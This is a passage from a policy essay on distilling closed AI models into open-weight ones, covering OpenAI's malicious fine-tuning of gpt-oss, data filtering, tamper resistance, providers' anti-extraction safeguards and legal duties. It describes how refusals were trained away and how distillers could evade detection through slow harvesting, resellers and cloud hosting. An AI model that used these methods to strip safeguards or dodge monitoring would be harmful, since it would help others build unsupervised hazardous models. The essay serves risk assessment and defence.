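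How long an attacker can wait also matters. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify which attackers they are worried about before testing, and lists time horizon as one of six attributes to define. An impatient attacker will use the teachers available now, while a well-funded group can wait for a better one. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Showing safety is even harder when the test depends on a forecast.

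Tse and colleagues tell developers to review periodically whether trends in capability have changed the level at which a release is acceptable, though they don't set a horizon. They say the wider ecosystem has to respond if a published model turns out to be too dangerous, because the developer can't take the model back. The developer could still repeat its test when a much stronger teacher appears, warn hosting sites and closed providers about the result, and take it into account in its next release.

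Once a horizon is set, the developer is at fault if it skips the test, ignores a bad result or uses a forecast that no competent forecaster would defend. It is not at fault merely because a teacher that nobody could reasonably have expected appears years later.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b was the first detailed attempt to measure how dangerous an attacker could make an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported the results of deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff took the role of an attacker who had technical expertise, strong reinforcement-learning software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who lacked the means to build such a model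 from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general ability intact. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including some about hands-on laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must exploit software or crack a code to find hidden text.

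The training improved the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. On OpenAI's internal biology tests it still scored below o3, one of the company's strongest closed models at the time, except on one test where it was a point ahead. On external tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints.

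The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The maliciously trained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, but often by only a small margin. The other three had not had the same harmful training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

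Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI used these results to assess whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the hazardous biological capabilities of open models. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and answered no to the first question. OpenAI also answered no to the second, because on most tests at least one existing open model scored close to the maliciously trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say that the findings contributed to the decision to release.

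The second answer depended partly on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out during the assessment. OpenAI was right to add them, since they were already public, but including them made it easier to conclude that gpt-oss changed little.

### What the simulated attack took from closed models

A small part of the simulated attack used outputs of stronger closed models. For the biology training, Wallace and colleagues had o3 insert errors into laboratory protocols from the internet, then trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from an internal precursor of o3. This ordinary distillation brought no improvement, even when gpt-oss first reworded the solutions in its own style.

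The "worst case" that OpenAI measured therefore combines the risk of the open weights with whatever o3 added. It lies somewhere between "open weights only" and "both" in the four worlds discussed earlier. Nobody can say how much of the biology gain came from o3, because Wallace and colleagues don't report a run without the o3-made exercises. It would be a mistake to attribute all of the measured capability to the open weights.

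Distillation might also achieve more than this result suggests. In biology, Wallace and colleagues used o3 to prepare exercises but describe no attempt to train gpt-oss on a large collection of o3's answers, the method that worked in the chemistry experiment. They tried that method only in cybersecurity. They attribute most of the model's failures there to weak general skills, such as managing time and using tools, which it had already practised extensively before release.

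OpenAI also had a more capable teacher, ChatGPT agent, which it had released a few weeks earlier as the first model it treated as High in biology and chemistry. The training that Wallace and colleagues describe doesn't appear to have used that model's answers. Even a test with a horizon of zero should include the strongest teacher already on sale, though it is unclear what such a test would have found. But OpenAI's simulated attacker did have better training software than most real distillers.

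Outside reviewers came close to raising the problem. SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 22 recommendations between them, and OpenAI acted on 11. It rejected a recommendation to calculate a combined score for closed and open models that accounted for refusals. OpenAI replied that its closed models hardly ever refused the test questions, most of which were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, so the score would reveal little about how open models might help with real malicious work that closed models refuse. That is a fair criticism of the proposed score, but the combined danger of the two kinds of model remained mostly unmeasured.

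Attribution was easy in this test because one company, OpenAI, owned the base model, supplied the teacher model and did the training. It also didn't have to get past its own account checks or filters. To run a proper test, a smaller base-model developer would have to buy access to another company's closed model and get that company's permission, since the terms probably forbid using its outputs to train a competitor.

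### The closed model as comparator and teacher

Tse and colleagues turn the worst-case test into general advice for developers. In their framework for Z.AI and Concordia AI, the risk of a release depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. They sort models into three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and should suspend the release of red-zone models.

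They also recommend lower capability thresholds for open weights than for closed models. A provider can test a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters and monitoring running. An open model with the same score on release day carries more risk, because more people can alter it and nobody can supervise them all. Suppose the threshold is 70 points for a closed model with safeguards, and later training could add 20 points to an open model's score. A developer that tests the open model only as released should set its threshold at 50.

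If the developer has already measured the model after the worst plausible training, it shouldn't subtract the same 20 points again. A somewhat lower threshold would still make sense, because the provider can watch for misuse and the open-weight developer can't. Tse and colleagues leave the size of the reduction to an overall judgement. They also consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

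A marginal-risk approach calls for developers to compare an open release with existing tools and proprietary models, then match their precautions to the model's position relative to the closed frontier. Under this approach, a release that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, while one well below them needs only lighter measures. The trouble is that when distillation is possible, a large gap also means the open model can gain more from the closed one.

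A hypothetical example shows how much the two effects can differ. The open base model stays the same, a closed provider launches a stronger model, and distillation always closes 40 percent of the gap between the open and closed models.

| | With the earlier closed model | With the new closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model's score | 60 | 90 |
| Open base's score as released | 40 | 40 |
| Distance behind the closed model | 20 | 50 |
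| Student's score after distillation | 48 | 60 |

After the new launch, a distiller can turn the open base model into a student that scores 12 points higher than was possible before. This student matches the earlier closed model but has none of that model's filters or monitoring. Yet the base looks less worrying if it is judged by its distance from the frontier, which has grown from 20 points to 50.

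The open weights' measured marginal risk is lower because they are compared with the closed model, even though distilling that same model into them raises their actual risk. In the earlier example, the weights had a marginal risk of 1 if the two models offered the same help and nobody distilled, but 10 with distillation.

In OpenAI's assessment, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper limit on what attackers could already get from closed models by evading their safeguards. They also used the same model to prepare some of the training data. The limit was reasonable as a rough one, but it may credit attackers with more help from o3 than they could really get, which would make the open weights appear to add less than they do.

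Which role matters more depends on how well the API's safeguards work. If they are easy to bypass, the closed model is a fair comparator. If they stop dangerous requests but allow harmless chemistry questions, a misuser gets little from the closed model directly but a great deal from an open model trained on its outputs. A provider that improves its refusals without hindering distillation can therefore increase the marginal risk of another developer's open weights.

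Developers should first estimate what a misuser can get from the closed model with its safeguards in place. They should then train their own base model on the closed model's outputs, test the resulting model, and compare the two results. Comparing the closed model with the base model before that training would miss what the base model can learn from those outputs.

### Filtering what the base learns

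A developer can make its model worse at learning hazardous material from a closed model by keeping such material out of the training data from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filter searched each document for suspicious terms. One version sent flagged documents to a small AI classifier for a second check, while a stricter version discarded them all, which removed about 8 percent of the documents used in the main phase of training. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

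The filtered models knew much less about the biology relevant to weapons and did as well as before on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models that had received safeguards only after their main training. However, they could still use the missing information when someone placed it in the prompt.

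Researchers don't appear to have tested whether a stronger teacher's outputs would restore what a developer has filtered out. The chemistry experiment used only about 9.7 million tokens of Claude's text, roughly a thirtieth of what the filtered models withstood, which is somewhat encouraging. But the two experiments covered different sciences and used very different models. A teacher can also explain clearly and exactly what the student lacks, which may teach more per token than ordinary scientific text.

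*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for models trained on protein sequences. The researchers measured how closely each model's predictions matched the ranking of laboratory results for viral proteins, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The filtered model initially scored 0.116 lower than an unfiltered one. After both were trained further on data that included viral proteins, the gap was 0.063. When the researchers first retrained the filtered model on the withheld data, no measurable gap remained. Filtering can therefore delay someone who has the missing data, but may not stop them. The experiment used the original withheld data, and a teacher's outputs might work better or worse.

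Distillation can also remove hazardous knowledge from a student model. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), one of O'Brien's filtered models served as the teacher for a student that already knew the hazardous biology. The student lost much of that knowledge and regained hardly any during later training on school mathematics. A model treated with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training, recovered the knowledge within the first pass through the same data. A developer might therefore use distillation from a filtered model to make an existing model safer without retraining it from scratch. However, training on mathematics is a mild test, and someone using distillation to restore the knowledge would choose a teacher that knows biology.

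*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) goes further than filtering by repeatedly interrupting training on filtered text to push the model away from predicting medical text correctly. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. This could matter a great deal for distillation, because a provider is more likely to notice a customer who needs 20 times as many answers. So far the method has been tested only on a small model's ability to predict medical text, not on its ability to help with a weapon.

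Filtering has not always worked. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved the amount it took from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology skills were still about as good as those of o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut this way. Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other studies that filtering works better for removing a whole scientific field than for removing a narrow topic.

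Llama improved at chemical-weapons tasks by learning harmless chemistry, so if a developer worried about distillation removes only the hazardous documents, the base model may still be able to learn the rest from a teacher model. Removing most of chemistry would probably make it much worse at learning from the teacher, but would also make it a poor model for chemists. Developers have to decide field by field whether that loss is acceptable. It may be acceptable for parts of virology but not for programming, where attackers and defenders need nearly the same skills.

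### Tamper resistance and staged release

A developer can also train a finished model to resist later changes. Inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues say that when other researchers attack the methods, even the best withstand only several hundred training steps. An attack of several thousand steps may still take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

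Casper and colleagues are unsure whether the difficulty of obtaining training data would slow attackers down. A closed model's API reduces that difficulty because attackers can use it to generate the data on request. Casper and colleagues also say that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant methods against attacks that use distillation. Tse and colleagues include distillation in a list of changes that developers should test for, but give no procedure for choosing a teacher model. Many tamper-resistant methods also aim to preserve refusals or hide knowledge that the model already has. The developer needs a model that is slow to acquire new knowledge to resist distillation, which is harder to build.

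Staged release is more dependable because it keeps the weights out of circulation for a while. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026, citing the risk that people could use it for harm as well as good. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write this account, which gives no details of what the partners found or whether they tried distillation.

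During the API stage, outsiders can use the model but can't freely retrain it. The developer can see what people ask for and withdraw access if something goes wrong. It could also offer supervised fine-tuning, which would show what customers want to turn the model into. Careful attackers would wait for the weights, so seeing no misuse during the API stage is weak evidence that nobody intends to misuse the weights.

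The delay is more useful for testing. The developer can have vetted partners train the model on the outputs of the strongest closed models, and repeat the test if a stronger one comes out before the planned release date. If the retrained model exceeds the limit, the developer can keep the original model behind an API. Z.AI could have done this with GLM-5.3 until the day it published the weights.

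## What the closed provider should answer for

A closed provider should count what its answers can teach as part of its own model's risk, just as a base developer should count what its weights can become. A base developer gets one chance to take precautions, but a provider can keep acting on the risk. It decides every day whether to keep selling the same service to the same customers, and it can change its safeguards overnight. In distillation, the student's new skill comes from the teacher. The provider earns money from the teacher's answers, sees who asks for them and knows that people are collecting them to train other models.

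Each step of this argument is partly true. The exceptions show which precautions a provider can fairly be expected to take and which ones other companies would have to take instead.

### Whether the skill comes from the teacher

The chemistry experiment supports the first step fairly well, since Llama learned much more from Claude's answers than from textbooks or its own outputs. Anthropic makes a broader claim in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company says its own research found that a distilled student can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects.

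Anthropic gives no scores for this finding, and the chemistry experiment supports it only modestly, because answers from distant sciences helped much less than answers from nearby ones. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make all distillation sound dangerous. But the claim is inconvenient for the company too, because if ordinary coding answers can teach a student model to attack computer systems, a filter that blocks only dangerous topics can't prevent the transfer.

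Commercial student models may also get much of their skill from sources other than the closed model. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes GLM 5.1, which the Chinese developer Z.AI allegedly distilled from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6 on ten in-house penetration tests, which require a model to find and exploit software weaknesses. If GLM 5.1 did learn from Opus 4.6, its additional skill must have come from its base model, Z.AI's own training or other teacher models. This is weak evidence because the test was small and the distillation is only alleged.

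According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI attributes the gains in this later model to a great deal more post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. The company says it kept the previous version's base model. This is compatible with distillation, because post-training is one of the stages where a distiller would use a teacher's outputs.

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add new restrictions. That is sensible advice for a government, but the same uncertainty gives a closed provider a reason to measure that contribution. The provider owns the teacher model, so it can train a public base model on the teacher's outputs without asking a competitor for permission.

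### What providers say they know

The best public evidence of what providers know comes from their accusations against other companies. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reported that in late June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of what it called the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. Anthropic's September report described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Google complained in February about a campaign against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) noted that OpenAI's account of the July campaign against its models came on September 30, amid rising tension over AI between Washington and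 Beijing.

| Provider's report | Who it accused | Scale it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 | Nobody by name | Over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks |
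| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Z.AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges in 17 days |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot | 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users |

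The June figures for Alibaba, which CyberScoop reports along with a count of 25,000 fraudulent accounts, may overlap with the September figures. The two sets also cover different periods, and the September numbers are larger, perhaps partly because detection improved. Anthropic gave no comparable totals for the other two laboratories, SenseTime and MiniMax.

The providers made all of these attributions themselves. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories in its February report with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. It says it traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders can't check these claims without the underlying records. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for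 the link to Moonshot. OpenAI was also unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users had ties to Moonshot or how often the attempts succeeded.

The accused companies have said little. Moonshot's denial in July concerned Kimi K3, so it doesn't address OpenAI's later account or Anthropic's claim that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' requests to Claude. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's allegations in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on September 9. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said they lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely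 used technique. Fudan University (2026) published an essay in May that also describes distillation as widely accepted in the industry. The technique is widely accepted, but that doesn't answer the charge about fake accounts.

The provider's own responsibility hardly depends on whether Anthropic and OpenAI named the right companies. By publishing these reports, they acknowledged that somebody was harvesting their outputs on a large scale. Anthropic also warned that models trained on its outputs were unlikely to keep its safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum gave a similar warning in February 2026. Since then, a large provider can't plausibly claim it didn't know that its answers might make someone else's model dangerous.

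In at least one case, Anthropic knew about a particular customer as well as the general danger. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. During the campaign Anthropic launched a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it. Anthropic's account doesn't make clear whether Anthropic had already detected the campaign by then. If it had, it would need a good reason for giving MiniMax a better model to learn from before shutting the accounts. If it detected the campaign only later, it needed faster detection.

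The published campaigns are also all enormous, which makes them a poor guide to the worst risks. Anthropic says distillation stands out through massive volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts. But someone training a chemical-weapons assistant might need only 10,000 examples, the largest number the chemistry researchers tried. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's alleged campaign would have produced that many in about five minutes. Spread over a month, 10,000 questions come to about 330 a day, which an ordinary chemistry company could easily send. Providers therefore know much less about the distillers who might pose the greatest danger to the public than about those who threaten their business.

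### Whether the provider profits

Anthropic says the networks behind these campaigns often use stolen credit cards and API keys, so the provider's income from harvested answers may come from another victim. The sums can still be large. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic to stop distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

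CNAS argues that American developers have strong incentives to prevent adversarial distillation, because helping a competitor costs them more than they earn from the extra API use. This seems right for a distiller like Alibaba. But a small group that wants a private weapons assistant doesn't compete with the provider, and its subscription is as profitable as anyone else's. Commercial self-interest will therefore lead providers to guard against distillation by competitors, but not necessarily by the small groups that pose the greatest risk. The safety duty has to include guarding against those groups too.

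### What the provider cannot see

CNAS divides the evidence of distillation into four kinds: the content of the prompts, who sends them, where the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. A provider can see nearly all of this when it serves its model through its own API, but it may see little or none when customers reach the model through a cloud company.

A request to Claude through Amazon Web Services (AWS) goes to Amazon, not to Anthropic. AWS promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the model's developer, a valuable promise to a hospital or a law firm. If a distiller splits a campaign between OpenAI's API, Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's, each company sees only part of the pattern.

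Other companies offer one connection to many providers' models and send each request to whichever is cheapest or best suited to it. Some resellers serve customers in countries where the provider doesn't sell. One Claude account that Anthropic examined in a biology case turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic could see the account but could learn little from it about who was asking the questions.

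Even a complete view of the traffic may not help if the requests come from real users, because people wrote them for normal purposes and they look normal. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. Those customers had ordinary reasons for asking, including an engineer who was building software for a state-owned company. Xiaomi, according to Anthropic, replayed conversations that customers had already had with Xiaomi's own models.

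The provider has least control over exchanges that someone else saved and sold. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. In such a case the distiller never contacts the provider, and a user who asked Claude for help with some code may never learn that an intermediary sold the conversation. It would be unreasonable to blame the provider for answering that user. But the provider could require companies that resell its model to keep only the transcripts they need and sell none, and it could cut off those that break these rules.

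The cloud arrangement doesn't fully excuse the provider, though. The provider chose to sell its model that way and accepted the privacy promise, much as a base developer chooses a form of release that it can't monitor. But with a cloud service, the cloud company can still monitor use, because it has the prompts and account records. It could run the provider's detection tools and pass on a warning without handing over the conversations.

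Cloud companies have less reason to do this on their own. CNAS notes that their business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead, and that they sell access to open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot too. A provider can make detection a condition of hosting its model. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's next step after the July campaign was to extend the protections on its own products to the versions of its models that partners host. If a cloud company refuses such a condition and the provider keeps supplying the model anyway, both should answer for what gets through.

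### What the new defences achieve

Providers have focused on protecting their models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic says one laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests for Claude's reasoning, most of which failed, and then built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning that distillers extract by an estimated 90 to 99 percent. It had tightened controls on how reasoning data moves between accounts, trained classifiers to recognise extraction attempts, and restricted customers who kept trying. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began. Accounts that appear to be resold or used from an unsupported country may also have to verify their identity.

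Anthropic's figure measures the tokens of hidden reasoning that distillers obtain from its platform, whereas the headline in The Straits Times refers to a sharp reduction in attacks. Distillers could make as many attempts as before and obtain fewer tokens. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements, without an independent audit, and doesn't show whether distillers have moved to other providers. Anthropic also admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

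The 99 percent figure also doesn't cover ordinary answers. The chemistry researchers trained Llama on those, so a 99 percent cut in extracted reasoning might have made no difference to their result. Even if Anthropic could cut all harvesting by 99 percent, a large campaign would still yield a lot of data. Lambert's lower estimate for the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February is 150 billion tokens. One percent of that is 1.5 billion tokens, about 150 times the size of the chemistry dataset.

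OpenAI has reported that the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0 percent to 0.2 percent in an internal test. The test measures how well OpenAI's protections work against the attacks it included, not how much data distillers have taken. If the same rates had applied to the 16,000 extraction requests in July, about 8,640 would have succeeded under the old protections and 32 under the new ones. But real distillers choose their own attacks, and they can repeat one that works until someone notices.

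Neither figure measures how much danger the protections remove. In OpenAI's cybersecurity study, exact reasoning gave students no consistent advantage after reinforcement learning, so a provider can't assume that removing 99 percent of the reasoning removes even half of the student's added skill.

A better test would train two copies of the same open base model, one on what a distiller could collect before the new safeguards and the other on what the same distiller could collect after them. The difference in hazardous skill between the two copies would show how much protection the safeguards give, which neither company's headline figure measures.

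### What stricter filtering costs customers

These defences also burden customers who have done nothing wrong. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, even when Claude produces no answer. The aim is to make repeated attempts expensive. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that depends on Claude. Anthropic offers a temporary workaround for one of the new restrictions, but warns that it can significantly increase output tokens, which customers pay for.

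Anthropic says its extraction filters wrongly block less than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Even at a rate that low, most of the blocked requests can be legitimate. For example, if customers send 100 million legitimate requests and distillers send 50,000, a filter that stops every extraction attempt and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate requests will block 50,000 requests from distillers and 100,000 from customers. These volumes are invented, and Anthropic's stated rate is lower than the one used here. Still, a provider that charges for blocked requests should refund the customers it blocks by mistake.

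Filters on subject matter can be far more disruptive. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that flagged queries about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of leading language models, including attempts at distillation. The South China Morning Post reports that the model automatically downgraded such requests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that Chinese developers "might find it nearly impossible" to use the model to speed up their own work. A university chemist with a routine question could face the same restriction.

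The demonstration system in the chemistry experiment refused 99.92 percent of the researchers' first set of harmless questions. A chemist who needed help with synthesis would have found it nearly useless, yet it did little to limit the student model.

The most serious objection to making the provider answer for what its outputs teach is that an open model may become dangerous by learning entirely from harmless answers. The provider could then prevent this only by refusing to help people who have every right to ask. No reasonable standard of care would require a company to stop teaching chemistry. But a provider can take into account a risk it can't eliminate, and it can take precautions that don't depend on judging each answer.

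Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology. Its report describes researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins that might become either painkillers or weapons. The filters were designed to let most of this work through, because classifiers can't reliably detect what a user intends to do with highly technical help. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users, and that confirming their legitimacy requires information about their accounts and institutions.

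The same approach would suit distillation. A provider could let verified laboratories ask as many chemistry questions as they need, and limit how many an anonymous account can ask on related hazardous subjects. It would have to keep some records long enough to notice someone collecting answers slowly. But some customers pay for a service that keeps no records, and students, small companies and people without conventional identity papers may struggle to pass the checks. These drawbacks are easier to justify for the few subjects where a student model could cause mass harm than for programming as a whole.

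### When distillers go elsewhere

A provider may object that strict safeguards only send distillers to a competitor. Anthropic's account of Z.AI gives this objection some support. Anthropic says Z.AI first tried to collect answers about cybersecurity from Fable while preparing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards had degraded the results. Z.AI's employees then turned to another American company's leading model and to Claude Opus 4.6, expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

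Anthropic offers this as evidence that Fable's safeguards worked, and they apparently did. But Opus 4.6 is also an Anthropic model. Anthropic says Z.AI used it mainly to grade answers from Z.AI's own model, which still contributes to training. A provider should therefore judge its protection by the least protected capable model it still sells. It can extend its newer filters to older models, limit their use in hazardous fields, or withdraw them.

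Pushing a distiller to an older model has some value, because older teachers improved Llama less in the chemistry experiment. But nothing is gained if the distiller switches to an equally good model from another company, at least until that company acts too.

A provider that supplied the answers isn't excused because a competitor would have supplied the same ones, for the same reason that neither of the two hunters was excused. But the objection shows why providers need to act together. Independent researchers recently found related weaknesses in how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google protect hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that after the three companies acknowledged the findings, the researchers could no longer reproduce the attacks. OpenAI has also shared what it learned from the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum and government channels.

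This kind of cooperation works best for a flaw that companies can describe to one another and fix. Tracking a distiller from one service to the next requires them to compare live customer information, which CNAS says legal constraints and privacy requirements restrict. A provider can answer for failing to share a warning that the law allows, but not for lacking information that the law forbids it to receive.

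### Counting distillation before launch

Besides its duties concerning customers and traffic, the provider has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to offer. Assessing what the model will do for its own users only partly answers that question, because a model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still produce outputs that are very effective for training another model that won't refuse.

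The earlier notation for base developers can be turned round for providers. Let $T_g$ be the new model as customers can reach it, with safeguards $g$ in place, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the set of open base models that are public today. The provider then estimates

$$D(T_g) = \max_{B \in \mathcal{B}} C(B, T_g),$$

which is the hazardous capability of the best student that a capable distiller could make from any of those bases with the answers it could get.

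Suppose the best student anyone can train from existing teachers scores 50 on a test of hazardous skill. A student trained from the new model would score 75 with that model's safeguards off and 68 with them on. Launching the model with its safeguards on would then raise the best score distillers can reach by 18 points, and the safeguards would prevent a further rise of 7. These figures are invented, but a provider that published real ones would tell the public much more than it does by reporting how many accounts it has banned.

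This test is easier for the provider than the corresponding one is for the base developer. The provider can use open bases that already exist, while the base developer has to predict which teachers other companies will launch later. The provider can repeat the test when a better base comes out, and restrict its service if the result is worse. The chemistry and cybersecurity experiments have already given Anthropic and OpenAI some of the experience they need.

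Companies classify distillation differently. Anthropic's September report lists it as one of seven areas of harm, alongside biological misuse and weapons development. According to The Decoder, Google called the campaign against Gemini intellectual property theft, a label that describes a loss to Google rather than a danger to the public. Anthropic's classification is more useful for safety. But the report covers abuse that has already happened, and before a provider opens its service, it needs to estimate what capabilities others could distill from its model.

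That estimate belongs in the safety frameworks that set the conditions for releasing a model, and in the system cards that report its test results. The way a framework defines its thresholds affects whether it covers distillation. If OpenAI applied its "High" threshold in biology only to people using its own service, for example, it could conclude that strong refusals were enough protection. To count distillation as a path to misuse, it would also have to assess whether training on its models' answers could bring an open model up to the same threshold.

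Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies let them lower their safeguards in response to a dangerous rival model with weaker protections. Neither company should be able to use that exception when the rival model became dangerous by learning from that company's model. Otherwise, a provider could fail to prevent distillation, cite the distilled model as proof that the danger already existed, and relax its safeguards. Distillers could then collect better answers and use them to train a more dangerous model.

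A provider that publicly accuses a developer of distilling its models should leave that developer's models out of the baseline when it decides how much protection its own service needs. It would be hard to prove how much a rival learned from a particular provider, so a workable rule can rely on the provider's own accusations instead. For example, Anthropic says Z.AI extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3, and cites an assessment by the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Given these claims, Anthropic couldn't fairly use GLM-5.3 as a reason to loosen the cyber safeguards on Claude.

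## How laws and governments assign the duty

The law imposes few of the duties described in the last two sections. As of December 2026, American federal policy on distillation deals almost entirely with foreign companies that take answers from American models. California, New York and the European Union regulate the safety of powerful models, but they decide who owes a duty mainly by computing power or revenue, and a distiller can make a dangerous student model with very little of either.

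Suppose a small American firm wants to build a chemistry tutor. It downloads an open base model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, opens an account with a closed provider under its own name, and collects about as many harmless chemistry answers as Kaunismaa and colleagues did. It trains the base model on those answers and publishes the resulting student model, which people in Europe also download. A stranger then uses the student model to help make a chemical weapon and injures several people.

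### Federal action against foreign distillers

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, on April 23, 2026. In it Michael Kratsios, the office's director, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he promised that the administration would share information about distillers with American companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

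NSTM-4 is a statement of policy, so it creates no duty for the base developer, the closed provider or the small firm. Kratsios raised the safety complaint as well as the commercial one, but he offered no measure that depends on how dangerous a student model is. ASIS International quotes his warning that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that the White House also recognised legitimate uses of distillation, including in developing open-weight models. The institute criticises NSTM-4 for giving no detail on how the government would hold distillers to account.

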